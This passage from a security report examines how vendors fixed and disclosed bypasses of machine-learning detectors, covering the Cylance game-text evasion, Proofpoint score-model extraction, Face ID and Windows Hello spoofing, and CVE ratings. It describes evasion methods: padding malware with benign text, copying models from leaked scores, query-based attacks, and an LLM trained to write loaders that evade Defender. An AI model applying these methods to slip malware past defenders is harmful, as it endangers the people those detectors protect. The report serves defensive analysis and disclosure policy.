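In its first statement, on Thursday, Cylance described what Skylight had bypassed as "the anti-malware component of the product". On Sunday, the company changed this to "one of the anti-malware components", without listing the others.

Cylance's claim that its product used other detection methods besides the AI is probably true. Permeh told Vice that the product also contained signatures and hand-written heuristics. But he had already said that the AI took precedence when the components disagreed, so the other methods offered customers little reassurance if the AI rated a malicious file harmless.

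The malware in Skylight's test should have been easy for the other components to detect. It included WannaCry, the ransomware that struck hospitals and businesses worldwide two years before. Adding text to a file defeats a signature that matches the file's exact contents, but a signature that looks for a pattern inside the program can still match. In *When machine learning is hacked*, Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, a Cylance competitor, told Mello that signatures detect known, well-behaved malware families at rates close to 100%. Either Cylance had no suitable signatures for many of these files, or the model's verdict overrode them. Ashkenazy blamed the failure on the lack of a second check.

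Cylance corrected its cloud scoring first and the agent later, so the fault evidently affected both. A customer could not have relied on the cloud to catch what the agent's local model missed.

### "Other layers would stop it"

In July 2019, BlackBerry Cylance implied, but did not state, that its other protections would have stopped the modified programs. Its notice to partners recommended limiting users' privileges and turning on two more parts of the product, Memory Protection and Script Control, in blocking mode. Memory Protection looks for techniques such as one program injecting code into another. Script Control blocks scripts and Office macros.

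Whether these layers would have helped depends on what the malware does. A program that injects code into another might trigger Memory Protection after the model has let it through. Ransomware that encrypts the user's documents can do so without injecting code or running a script, so neither layer is aimed at it. In March 2019, testers at MDSec had also reported ways to bypass or disable some of these controls.

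A simple test of the "other layers" argument would be to run the modified files that pass the model with each layer switched on and count how many still do harm. Skylight did part of this when it ran modified programs on virtual machines with Cylance active, and nothing stopped them. But it did not say how many of the 384 it ran, or whether Memory Protection and Script Control were on. It may not have had the enterprise edition, since it later asked readers who did to check the fix. Cylance had the product, the files it had used internally and control of every setting, but it published no such test. The best available evidence therefore counts against the argument, but it does not settle whether the files would still do harm on a customer's machine with every protection switched on.

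Cylance had already been in a dispute over layers and settings in 2017. That March, *Bypassing Cylance*, a five-part series by the tester David Fletcher of Black Hills Information Security, reported that several remote-access tools had run undetected on a customer's network that Cylance protected. Black Hills tested the network in its existing configuration.

Cylance objected to almost every part of the setup. It said the tools had only run and opened a connection, and that Black Hills had not used most of them to inject code or download anything harmful. It also said that the series did not explain how an attacker would get onto the machine, and that none of the tools had tried to change protected parts of the system, which would have required higher privileges. Cylance was still checking whether its product had missed something or whether the testers had "just configured it improperly".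 It added that researchers should report problems before publishing them.

Fletcher, of Black Hills, had already conceded that he had not inspected the configuration before the test and that it might contain errors. In his experience such errors were common, which was why he tested real deployments instead of accepting their stated level of protection. He also credited Cylance with blocking every attempt to use Meterpreter, a widely used attack tool.

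The argument continued in the comments under the first article. A Cylance reseller, Stephen Smith, asked how anyone could call it a bypass if the customer had left protections off. "John", apparently John Strand of Black Hills, answered that the customer had configured the product to block PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, and that the block had been very easy to get around. He would not publish the settings because they belonged to the customer.

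In the third article, Fletcher said he had examined the configuration and found that Script Control was set to block PowerShell but covered only one of the programs that can run PowerShell scripts. A badly configured network does not explain that gap. Cylance partly conceded the point, saying that it was already working to tighten Script Control, but added that it had seen this behavior only in tests and never in real malware.

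Cylance was right that a connection is not yet damage and that one customer's network cannot show how the product performs at its best settings. But as Black Hills correctly pointed out, customers' protection depends on the settings they have. Black Hills' findings mostly concern remote-access tools and script blocking, so they provide little evidence of how easily anyone could manipulate the model. They are directly relevant, however, to Cylance's 2019 advice that partners switch on the same Script Control. Some customers presumably had it off, since Cylance had to give this advice, and those customers lacked the extra layer of protection.

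### Retests and later accounts

Skylight discussed the bypass again at a security conference in Sydney on September 7, 2019, and reported that it still worked on Cylance's home edition, Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the enterprise edition, but Skylight could not verify this and asked readers to try. No independent retest of the enterprise edition appears to be public.

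The finding damages both sides. Five weeks earlier, Cylance had told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the vulnerability and deployed the patch to customers, without mentioning any exception for home users. Skylight had defended its disclosure by saying that it withheld the details to protect Cylance's customers. But on September 7 it named the game and released the list of text, while reporting that home users were still exposed.

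Release notes from Dell, which sold Cylance's agent under the name Threat Defense, suggest that the repair reached some business customers in stages. On August 14, Dell released a version that fixed a problem in reading program files that had allowed a "bypass of the local scoring engine". An updated model with extra protection against tampering followed on September 18. Dell does not mention Skylight, so the connection is an inference, but the releases match the kinds of change Cylance announced in July. If they are the same changes, Dell's customers waited about two months for the new model.

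After the September update, the new agent reanalyzed files that the old one had rated unsafe or abnormal, but not those it had rated safe. A malicious file that had already passed because of the added text could therefore keep its safe rating. Rescoring every safe file on every machine would have taken much longer.

A new test could no longer settle what the 2019 patch achieved, because the product has changed too much. The security company Arctic Wolf now owns it, and its *Fixed issues in the Windows agent* calls the product Aurora Protect Desktop.

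Some of the staff involved later described the episode as more serious than Cylance's statements did. Chris Sestito, who ran threat research at Cylance and later co-founded HiddenLayer, told the podcast Sales Bluebird in 2023 that he and his co-founders had led the response. He said that the attack was novel, that the team "had to figure a lot out", and that the work ended only when "everything was redeployed". Malcolm Harkins, who had answered Black Hills on Cylance's behalf in 2017, also later worked for HiddenLayer.

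Sestito called the event "highly consequential" in a second interview, Genealogy of Cybersecurity's *Innovation Sandbox Winner, Hidden Layer, on ML System Attacks and MITRE Atlas*. Asked why the public hears so little about attacks on machine-learning models, he said many companies never notice them, and those that do are "not under any major obligation to tell everybody".

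## What retraining, new signatures and silent updates repair

A vendor that accepts a report of a reusable model bypass can write a signature for the published trick, remove or cap the features that the trick abuses, retrain the model on evasive examples, hide the model's scores, or add a second detector. Vendors often combine these repairs, as Cylance did in 2019. The repairs differ in which attacks they stop and how many false alarms they cause.

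### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical detector adds up points for a program's features and blocks any program that scores 5 or more. Packed code adds 3 points, and writing into another program's memory adds 5. Each line of text typical of video games subtracts 1, because many harmless programs in the training data were games.

A piece of ransomware has packed code and writes into other programs' memory, so it scores 8 and the detector blocks it. An attacker then copies six lines of game text into the file. The score falls to 8 - 6 = 2, and the ransomware passes. A real game with packed code, an anti-cheat tool that writes into other programs' memory, and six different lines of game text also scores 2 and should pass.

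The vendor tries each repair separately:

- Signature: it blocks any file that contains the six copied lines.
- Cap: it limits the total deduction for game text to 2 points.
- Retraining: the new model subtracts only half a point per line of game text. It also subtracts 4 points for complete version information, which the real game has and the ransomware lacks.
- Hidden scores: the product shows only "blocked" or "allowed".
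- Second detector: a behavior rule stops any program that starts to encrypt large numbers of documents.

| Repair | Ransomware with the copied lines | Ransomware with six other lines | Real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, passes | 2, passes | 2, passes |
| Signature | 2, but the signature blocks it | 2, passes | 2, passes |
| Cap | 6, blocked | 6, blocked | 6, blocked (false alarm) |
| Retraining | 5, blocked | 5, blocked | 1, passes |
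| Hidden scores | 2, passes | 2, passes | 2, passes |
| Second detector | 2, stopped when it starts encrypting | 2, stopped when it starts encrypting | 2, passes |

Retraining gives the best results in the table, but only until the attacker also copies the game's version information. The ransomware then scores 8 - 3 - 4 = 1 and passes again. The behavior rule does nothing against a program that steals passwords without encrypting documents.

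### Signatures

A signature is usually the quickest repair, because the vendor can write and deliver one within hours without changing the model. It normally causes few false alarms, since few harmless files contain the exact pattern, unless the pattern was copied from a real program. If the attacker in the example had copied the six lines from the real game, the signature would block the game too, and the vendor would have to exempt it.

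An outsider can check whether a vendor has only added a signature by testing the original bypass file and then a version with different added material. If the detector blocks the first but passes the second, the vendor has probably added a signature for the published material without fixing the weakness.

### Removing or capping features

A cap works against any material that acts through the capped feature, including material nobody has tried yet. It doesn't limit the other features, and malware that scores near the threshold can still evade detection. In the example, an unpacked program that writes into other programs' memory scores exactly 5, and game text can lower that to 3 even with the cap.

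The false alarms can be a serious problem because the model may have relied on the feature to recognize harmless programs. Ashkenazy raised this objection in the Cylance case.

A feature in a neural network has no single weight, because its effect depends on the other features. So the vendor has to cap the feature's value before it reaches the model, for instance by counting no more than two lines of game text. The vendor then has to check the new scores on a large set of harmless files, which takes longer than writing a signature. If the product shows its scores, an outsider can test for a cap by repeatedly adding the same material and checking whether the score stops falling.

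### Retraining on evasive examples

In adversarial training, the vendor makes evasive versions of malicious files, labels them as malicious and trains the model on them along with the ordinary files. In a 2020 note about neural networks in general, CERT/CC called this the only well-tested defense against such manipulation. It said the training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that the model is safe.

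The benefit of retraining may not last. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) describes a laboratory test in which five standard classifiers caught every evasive file after retraining. The researchers then retrained their attack program against the updated classifiers. Two of the classifiers caught none of the new files, and the best caught 14.66%. A rival attack program, Mal-LSGAN, did less well, and two of the five classifiers still caught everything it produced. A vendor that tests its retrained model against only one attack may therefore get a misleading result.

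Google repaired Magika, a model that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right specialized scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it. Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same version. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public copy to make Magika misidentify 90% of files in each of seven formats by changing no more than 13 bytes.

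They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed and removed its extension so that Gmail would not route it based on its file name. The experiment therefore shows that the attack could work in the full system, but not how often it would.

The researchers first tried retraining Magika from a different random starting point. With 10 changed bytes, attacks built on one such model worked on another only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target model. But when the researchers built attacks against several substitute models at once, the success rate rose back toward the original level. A vendor therefore cannot prove that it has fixed a bypass by showing that a researcher's old files no longer evade the detector.

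Adversarial training did better against small changes but reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Training on changes of up to 10 bytes cut accuracy from 99% to 97%, which tripled the errors from 10,000 to 30,000 per million files. Training on changes of up to 15 bytes cut accuracy below 90%. These errors concern file type, so they do not translate directly into false malware alarms. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time, and the researchers did not pursue the method further.

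A retrained model also takes longer to reach customers than a new signature, especially when the model runs on their machines. Outsiders usually learn that a vendor has changed a model only if the vendor says so, as Apple did about the models behind Face ID. To test properly whether the new model is harder to evade, they need to run a new search for evasive files against it and compare the effort with what the old model required.

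### Hiding scores and other details

Hiding a detector's score doesn't change any verdict, but it slows an attacker's search for a bypass by making it harder to see whether a change is helping. In the worked example, an attacker who can see the score sees one added line lower the ransomware's score from 8 to 7. If the product shows only the verdict, the attacker sees "blocked" after one, two and three lines, and "allowed" after the fourth.

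The delay may be short. In *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 11 antivirus products that revealed only whether they considered a file malicious. They needed an average of about 67 queries per malicious file to find the parts that affected a product's verdict. They used what they learned to modify other malicious files, and 83.78% of these got past the products. The study covered only files of up to 1 MB and scans made before a program runs, so behavior rules might have stopped some of the modified files once they ran.

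Hiding scores makes false alarms harder for customers to investigate, though it does not add new ones. It also makes other repairs harder to verify, because outsiders can no longer see whether a cap has taken effect.

Before Gmail's new model reads a file, Google's system scrambles the selected bytes with a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the method but not the key and had trained 512 substitute models. That attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, but more rounds would make the model much less accurate.

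CERT/CC warned in its 2020 note that defenses based on preprocessing the data fail once the attacker knows about them. Google's test addresses this concern only for attacks developed on the public copy of Magika. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attacks could still work for someone who obtains the key or sends enough test files to Gmail itself. They claim only that having the public copy no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

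Google released the code for the defense, but outsiders do not have Gmail's key or its current model. They can resend old samples, which would probably fail against any retrained model.

### Adding a second detector

A second detector can catch a file that fools the first if the two do not share a weakness. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) estimated the effect from 200 evasive files scanned by 67 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Groups of ten randomly chosen engines reached a detection rate of 99.5%. The estimate does not cover an attacker who knows which ten engines a customer uses and tests files against all of them.

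False alarms add up too. If ten detectors each flag 0.1% of harmless files and their mistakes do not overlap, together they flag 1%, or 10,000 in a million harmless files. The vendor can reduce these false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree before it blocks a file, but it then misses malware that only one detector catches.

Commercial products already combine detection methods, which may be why some attacks on models work poorly against them. Yang and colleagues also tried an older attack that, like Skylight's, adds material from harmless programs. On average it got only 9.43% of files past the 11 products. The researchers explain that a product may still match the malicious patterns left in the file. Such a match helps only if a signature can overrule the model, which was not the case in Cylance's product.

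A vendor can ship a new behavior rule quickly, but a second model needs the same training and testing as the first. If the product has a separate switch for each layer, a customer can turn the layers off one at a time to find out which one stops the file.

### What later scans of the same files show

Researchers can also follow repairs from outside by keeping a set of evasive files and scanning them again later. Yang and colleagues rescanned their files after three and seven months, using updated versions of seven of the 11 products in their study. They left out the other four because these were offline tools or no longer on sale.

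After seven months, the share of modified files that evaded detection had fallen by an average of only 7.26 percentage points. Microsoft Defender improved most, by 16.08 points, which would bring its share from about 82% to about 66%. ClamAV improved by 14.20 points. The researchers also retested harmless programs to which they had added small pieces of malicious files. The products had wrongly flagged 91.00% of these at the start and still flagged 83.79% after seven months.

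The researchers worked in isolated environments, and their ethics statement does not mention sending samples to the vendors. Their figures therefore probably measure routine updates. A vendor that received the samples could have done much better, at least on those samples.

Better detection does not reveal which repair a vendor made. Yang and colleagues traced ClamAV's verdicts to its public signatures for 96.64% of the samples, so new signatures probably account for most of its improvement. Defender, which uses machine-learning models as well as signatures, improved by about the same amount, but its improvement could have come from new signatures, a retrained model or both. A visible score would not necessarily identify the repair, since signatures can override the score in some products, such as Elastic's.

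Scans on VirusTotal have the same limitation. In *URET* (2023), modifying 38 malicious files reduced their average detection rate from 82% to 58%, and one engine caught only 6% of the modified files. The researchers note that VirusTotal mixes signature-based engines with others. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (2021) used 64 engines and reports that those using AI are hard to separate from the rest because vendors are unlikely to disclose their methods.

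The timing of a retest matters too. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) describes rescanning files eight months after data collection ended, to give vendors time to update their signatures. After that long, a higher detection rate may mostly reflect signatures for files that vendors have since received. For *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* (2020), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files for a year, partly because nobody knew when verdicts could be considered stable. A single retest could record a verdict that changes again the next day.

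Testing evasive files on VirusTotal can itself improve detection, because VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security vendors. A better design would keep some evasive files private and scan them only on disconnected machines. If a later version of the detector catches the uploaded files but misses the private ones, the vendor has probably added signatures. If it catches both, the vendor has made a broader repair, possibly a new model or a more general rule.

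### Two evasions of Microsoft Defender

In August 2025, Outflank, which sells attack tools to security testers, presented a small language model it had trained to write programs that load malware without alerting Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for businesses. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* reports that just over 8% of the model's attempts set off no alerts. According to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*, the work took about three months and the training cost up to $1,600. General-purpose models did much worse. DeepSeek's R1, for example, succeeded 1.1% of the time.

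Even with an 8% success rate, an attacker can afford to keep trying, because each attempt costs a fraction of a cent. If attempts were independent, eight would give about a 49% chance of at least one success. A signature for one of the programs would do little, because the model can write a different program each time.

Hiding information would also be difficult. Outflank trained the language model by rewarding it for programs that caused fewer and less severe alerts, and Microsoft cannot hide alerts from customers who need them to respond to attacks. However, Microsoft could retrain its detectors, because Outflank released the model publicly and Microsoft can use it to generate as many examples as it needs.

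It is unclear whether Microsoft did so. Neither Outflank nor Windows Central mentions a report to Microsoft or quotes a reply, and the company does not appear to have responded publicly.

In a smaller case, Mundrathi (2026) reported a bypass to Microsoft on February 9, 2026, and writes that the company did then update Defender's signatures. The post, *DITTOWARE*, describes a student project that combined several known evasion techniques in a program that only opened the Windows calculator. On VirusTotal, 63 of 72 products missed the program, including Defender. The post mentions neither a CVE ID nor a bounty.

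Mundrathi proposed four broader changes, including closer monitoring of system calls, but does not say whether Microsoft adopted any of them. The post also gives no result for a later scan. Every build of the program produced a slightly different file, so a signature for one exact file would have missed the next build. Scanning a fresh build would have shown whether Microsoft's signature covered other builds. The report concerned a single program, so it was closer to a missed sample than to a reusable model bypass, and a signature may have been a reasonable response.

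### Arguments for and against silent fixes

A vendor that fixes a cloud model can protect every customer at once, and an advisory would give customers nothing to install. Musser and colleagues point out that flaws may be short-lived when a company keeps retraining its model on new data, and that an attack may not work on every version. If vendors published an advisory for each of these changes, customers could easily overlook the few that mattered.

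Vendors can also argue that an announcement helps attackers. The argument is most convincing for models that run on customers' machines, because some customers install updates late and remain exposed after the announcement. For example, Cylance's home edition was still vulnerable when Skylight named the game in September 2019.

However, some attackers will notice an unannounced fix. Sophos found scripts on an attacker's device for repeatedly developing malware and testing it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Anyone with such a setup can see when a trick stops working, or that it still works on an older version of a product. Keeping a fix quiet is more useful against attackers who have never discovered the trick.

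When a vendor fixes a bypass silently, customers do not know to search for malware that got in before the fix. The update may not find that malware either. Dell's 2019 agent, for example, did not recheck files that the old version had rated safe. Customers on an older release also cannot tell whether they are still exposed. The person who found the bypass may have to discover the fix without being told, as Zoller did with Bitdefender.

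Vendors could avoid much of this harm without publishing how the bypass works. A short notice could list the affected versions and the date of the fix, advise customers whether to rescan old files, and credit the finder. Google came close to this with Magika. It changed Gmail's model first, and Nasr and colleagues then published the success rates before and after the repair but did not release their attack code publicly. Most of them worked for Google and had the Gmail team's cooperation, an advantage that outside finders lack.

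A vendor whose detector runs only in the cloud has little reason to stay silent about a bypass once the fix is in place, because no customer still depends on the old model. A vendor whose model runs on customers' machines has a better case for waiting until most of them have updated, but not for staying silent permanently.

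## Bypasses that were given a CVE: Proofpoint and Face ID

Unlike the Cylance bypass, two weaknesses in learned detectors that became public in September 2019 have CVE IDs. One was in an email filter from Proofpoint, an American security company, and the other was in Face ID, the face recognition that unlocks Apple's phones and tablets. Proofpoint advised customers to adjust their settings and announced no change to its model. Apple improved its models and listed the improvement among its security fixes.

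### How researchers copied Proofpoint's model

Proofpoint's Email Protection scores incoming messages to help identify spam. It also writes details of the scoring into a message header that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers collected scores from the product and used them to train a copy of the scoring model. They released the code from their talk at DerbyCon, a security conference, as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

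An attacker can use such a copy to find words that improve an email's score without sending anything to a Proofpoint customer. Those words will probably improve the score in the original too. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers got malicious emails past the live system this way, but the entry gives no success rate.

Outsiders could obtain the scores from bounce messages. If someone wrote to a nonexistent address, Proofpoint's filter could score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the score header attached.

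### Who assigned the ID

MITRE, the nonprofit that leads the CVE Program, reserved and published the ID on March 30, 2020, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*. This was more than six months after the talk. The record does not name who requested the ID. Proofpoint apparently could not assign IDs itself at the time, since RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the Proofpoint CNA?* dates the company's first records as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to 2022.

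MITRE did not need Proofpoint's agreement to assign a CVE. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes the CVE rules of the time, which left most decisions about what counted as a vulnerability to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). If a report described something with "a negative impact", the CNA could treat it as a vulnerability.

The record lists Email Protection as affected "through 2019-09-08". That is more likely the date when the researchers went public than the date of a fix. CVEfeed's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) shows that their code appeared online early on September 9. Proofpoint later listed all versions of the product as affected.

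### What Proofpoint told its customers

The CVE record links to two advisory pages on Proofpoint's website, which are apparently the same document because the second page's address contains the advisory number printed on the first. In *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the CVE ID, Proofpoint announced no patch, retrained model or new version. It recommended a setting called Recipient Verification, which prevents the bounces by keeping messages for nonexistent addresses from reaching the customer's mail server. Customers could also stop adding the score header, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective.

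Both steps make it harder to collect new scores. But Recipient Verification closes only the bounce route, so someone with a mailbox at a customer could still read the header on incoming mail. Neither changes how the model scores an email, so an attacker who already had a copy of the model could use it until Proofpoint changed the model for another reason. Proofpoint classed the remedy as a temporary fix and the attack code as functional in the codes that accompany its severity score.

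Proofpoint argued that the attack depended on three assumptions: that the company did not update its spam rules, that the customer's servers sent bounces, and that the customer relied on the copied engine alone. It said that it updated the rules every five minutes and that the "vast majority" of customers also used a newer engine, which adapts to each recipient in real time. It added that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the copied engine was not used to detect malware.

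The newer engine is the best of these arguments, because a single copy cannot easily reproduce scores that vary by recipient. But some customers evidently did not have it, and Proofpoint did not say how many. The frequent updates would help only if they changed the scores enough to make a copy inaccurate, and the company did not report how quickly that happened. It could have measured the remaining risk by writing emails using the researchers' public code, sending them through the full product and counting how many were delivered.

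In its response on the copied model, Proofpoint referred to "research" and a "technique" and never called the problem a vulnerability. It did use that word for a parser evasion from the same period. Proofpoint (2020) wrote that its Enterprise Protection product "contains a vulnerability", because malformed emails could carry malicious attachments past its scanning. The CVE Program's *CVE-2019-19680* lists the unpatched versions by number. The parser flaw was more serious, since it affected virus detection, but it was also a discrete defect that engineers could repair.

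Today Proofpoint would probably deal with such emails through routine retraining. In a model card from June, Proofpoint (2026) describes retraining its detection models on errors that its analysts have confirmed. A new model first runs alongside the old one on live traffic, and the company releases it only if it performs better. The card does not mention emails written to fool a model, or any notice to customers when retraining stops a known evasion.

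### The severity score, line by line

The CVE record rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. CVSS calculates this number from eight values, together called a vector.

| Part of the vector | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work remotely |
| Attack complexity | High | Success depends on conditions the attacker does not control |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
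| User interaction | None | No other person has to do anything |
| Scope | Unchanged | The harm stays within the vulnerable system |
| Confidentiality | Low | The attacker learns some restricted information |
| Integrity | None | The attacker alters nothing |
| Availability | None | The system keeps working |

The only harm in Proofpoint's vector is a small loss of confidentiality, which describes the leaked scores. The rating leaves out the evasion, although MITRE's description of the flaw mentions both. When an email gets a better score than it deserves, the attacker learns nothing new, but the filter's output is wrong, which is closer to a loss of integrity. Cisco rated its Snort flaw as a loss of integrity.

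Readers could not tell this from the score alone, because the formula also gives 3.7 for a low loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. A low loss of both would have scored 4.8.

The first rating was much higher. According to the change history on CVEfeed, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, initially listed high losses of both confidentiality and integrity. Its vector of April 2, 2020, scores 9.1, or critical, under the CVSS formula. The NVD added a link to Proofpoint's response on April 24 and replaced its vector with the one in the table on May 5. Proofpoint had published the same eight values under the heading "Revised CVSS Score", so the NVD probably adopted the vendor's assessment. MITRE added the vector to its own record in 2024.

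The first rating was too high, because the researchers had not gained access to customers' mail or control of the filter. But Proofpoint did not explain why it rated the loss of integrity at zero. Its best defense is that the copied score was only an interim value, so improving it might not change the final verdict. The score presumably still influenced the verdict, since Proofpoint said only that the product did not use it "directly".

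The databases also classify the flaw differently. The NVD first used the CWE category for improper input validation. In 2021 it switched to "Incorrect Comparison", which NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) still lists. Neither category describes leaked scores. AVID lists the case as an adversarial example, meaning an input built to fool a model. This category covers the evasion, which the severity score leaves out.

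### Face ID

Apple released iOS 13 on September 19, 2019, less than two weeks after Pearce and Landers published their code. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists a Face ID flaw alongside memory errors and browser bugs. The flaw let a 3D model built to look like the phone's owner unlock the phone. Apple wrote that it had addressed this "by improving Face ID machine learning models" and credited Wish Wu of Ant-Financial's Light-Year Security Lab. Apple itself assigned the flaw CVE-2019-8760, according to cert.dk's *CVE-2019-8760 (GCVE-0-2019-8760)* (2019).

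Apple does not compete with antivirus vendors on detection rates, but the comparison is useful because Face ID fits the definition of a learned detector. It bases its verdict on a trained model, and Wu had found an input that produced the wrong verdict. Apple published an ordinary security fix, with a CVE ID, credit to Wu and a version that users could install, even though a model usually has no faulty line of code to correct.

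Apple did not disclose how many replica faces Wu had tried or how often they worked, so it is unclear whether Wu had a reusable method or a few lucky successes. It also did not say how it improved the models, though this normally means retraining or replacing them. It did not report whether the new models rejected the real owner more often, the equivalent of a higher false positive rate.

The same problem returned twice. Wu also found CVE-2021-30863, which Apple fixed in iOS 15 "by improving Face ID anti-spoofing models", as quoted in iDownloadBlog's *iOS 15 adds improved Face ID anti-spoofing models*. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-41069* (2024), which covers a flaw that Apple fixed in iOS 17, describes the attack in almost the same words and again attributes the fix to better anti-spoofing models.

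Apple's first fix may have stopped only the replicas that Wu had reported. Wu may also have built better replicas later, or Apple may have accidentally weakened the protection when it changed the models for other reasons. Apple published too little to tell these explanations apart. If Apple had retrained the models without announcing its three fixes, outsiders would not know that the problem had returned.

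Unlike the Proofpoint rating, the Face ID ratings count the wrong verdict as harm. Tenable's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) and *CVE-2021-30863* (2021) both give a score of 6.8, based on physical access to the phone and high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA rated the 2023 flaw 5.5, with a high loss of integrity and no other harm. The raters evidently disagree about whether to count everything an intruder could do with an unlocked phone or only the false login.

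### A similar flaw in Windows Hello

In April 2025 Microsoft published a CVE record for Windows Hello, a sign-in system that can recognize a user's face. The CVE Program's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) identifies the flaw as the recognition system's inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations", changes to an input that cause a model to misread it. Microsoft rated the flaw 5.1, with a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, while the rating for the Proofpoint flaw includes only a loss of confidentiality.

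Microsoft treated the report like any other Windows bug report. In its advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MSRC_CVE-2025-26644* (2025), it rated the flaw "Important", credited three researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and told customers they had to act. It listed the fixed versions of Windows but did not say whether the update contained a retrained model.

Microsoft placed the flaw in CWE-1039, the category for manipulated inputs. GCVE's *CWE-1039* lists only six vulnerabilities, and CVELogic's *CWE-1039* lists three. At least two of the six do not involve fooling a recognition model. One is the Snort flaw, and the other is in a chatbot that users could manipulate into listing other people's credentials. The Proofpoint flaw and the 2023 Face ID flaw are in other categories, so a search for CWE-1039 would miss them.

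### What separates these cases from Cylance

| Case | Who assigned the CVE ID | Harm in the severity rating | Announced remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance, 2019 | Nobody | CERT/CC gave no rating | Changes to parser, model and features |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | MITRE | Low loss of confidentiality | Customer settings |
| Face ID, 2019 | Apple | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Improved models |
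| Face ID, 2023 | Apple | High loss of integrity | Improved models |
| Windows Hello, 2025 | Microsoft | High loss of integrity | Windows update |

A CVE ID does not require a leak, because the Face ID bypass received one even though nothing leaked and Apple's fix was to the models themselves. A discrete leak or defect could otherwise have explained why some bypasses received CVE IDs. Proofpoint's product sent scores to people outside the customer's organization, and a customer could stop this by removing one header. Skylight did not need such a leak, because it had its own copy of Cylance's product to study. The 2025 EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, both leaked data and evaded a classifier. The record for CVE-2025-32711, reproduced by GCVE (2025), covers the disclosure of data and does not mention the classifier.

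What people expect of a product may matter more. They expect a login to admit only the owner, and a single wrong verdict can give a stranger access to the phone. Antivirus customers expect some misses, and a file that passes still has to run to do harm. This difference would explain why Apple and Microsoft treated fooled models as vulnerabilities. But it is a difference of degree, because face recognition makes errors too. It also does not explain why a spam filter received a CVE ID, or why Cisco assigned one to a failed inspection in Snort.

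The vendor's willingness to treat a flaw as a vulnerability explains more of the cases. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco can assign CVE IDs for their own products, and all three chose to. The rules that Spring and colleagues quote even required others to accept a vendor's view that an issue in its own product was a vulnerability. Yet Proofpoint's flaw received an ID even though the company avoided the word "vulnerability", and Cylance's flaw received none even though Cylance used the word. CERT/CC, which published the note on Cylance, was authorized to assign CVE IDs by 2020 at the latest, so it may well have been able to assign one to the Cylance flaw.

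Somebody has to request a CVE ID, and the simplest explanation may be that nobody did for the Cylance bypass. Someone presumably asked MITRE for the Proofpoint ID. Skylight had little reason to request one because it did not consider its finding a software vulnerability, and Cylance had little to gain from another public record of its failure. CERT/CC gave no reason, so this is a guess. If it is right, the missing ID is weak evidence of how serious the Cylance bypass was.

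A CVE ID has practical effects for customers. As Spring and colleagues explain, US government agencies usually read an instruction to patch all known vulnerabilities as covering those in the NVD, which lists only flaws with CVE IDs. Scanning tools look up a product's version number to find the flaws that affect it. This works for Face ID, because any compatible phone running a version older than iOS 13 lacks the first fix. It does not work for Proofpoint, because the record gives a date instead of a version number and the remedy is a setting that a version check cannot detect. Cylance's fix did have a version number, so a CVE ID would have been more useful to its customers than it was to Proofpoint's.

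## Whether an evasion meets the definition of a vulnerability

Apple and Microsoft assigned CVE IDs when researchers fooled their face recognition, while Bitdefender withdrew its IDs for archives that hid malware from its engine. All three could claim to follow the usual definition of a vulnerability, because that definition depends on what a vendor promises its product will prevent. Vendors of machine-learning detectors rarely put that promise in writing.

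### CERT/CC's definition

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows "the violation of an explicit or ...". A security policy here is the stated or implied promise of what a product will prevent. Spring and colleagues also quote CERT/CC's list of possible causes: software defects, configuration or design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment.

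Under this definition, a vendor cannot reject a report just because its engineers find no faulty line of code. Design decisions, including the choice of a model's features and training data, can also cause vulnerabilities. In 2009, Dubrovin objected to Zoller that nobody had used the trick in real attacks. That objection also fails, because the definition only requires that a violation be possible.

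A product can become vulnerable without changing. Spring and colleagues give the example of buildings, which had no airplane-related vulnerabilities before airplanes were invented. Similarly, a detector may withstand attackers who alter files by hand but fail once a language model can write new variants for a fraction of a cent each.

The policy is the difficult part of the definition to apply. Everyone understands that a login screen should admit only the account's owner, so the vendor does not need to write this down. An antivirus product has no policy this obvious, because vendors and customers both know that it will miss some malware.

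### The CVE rules and who applies them

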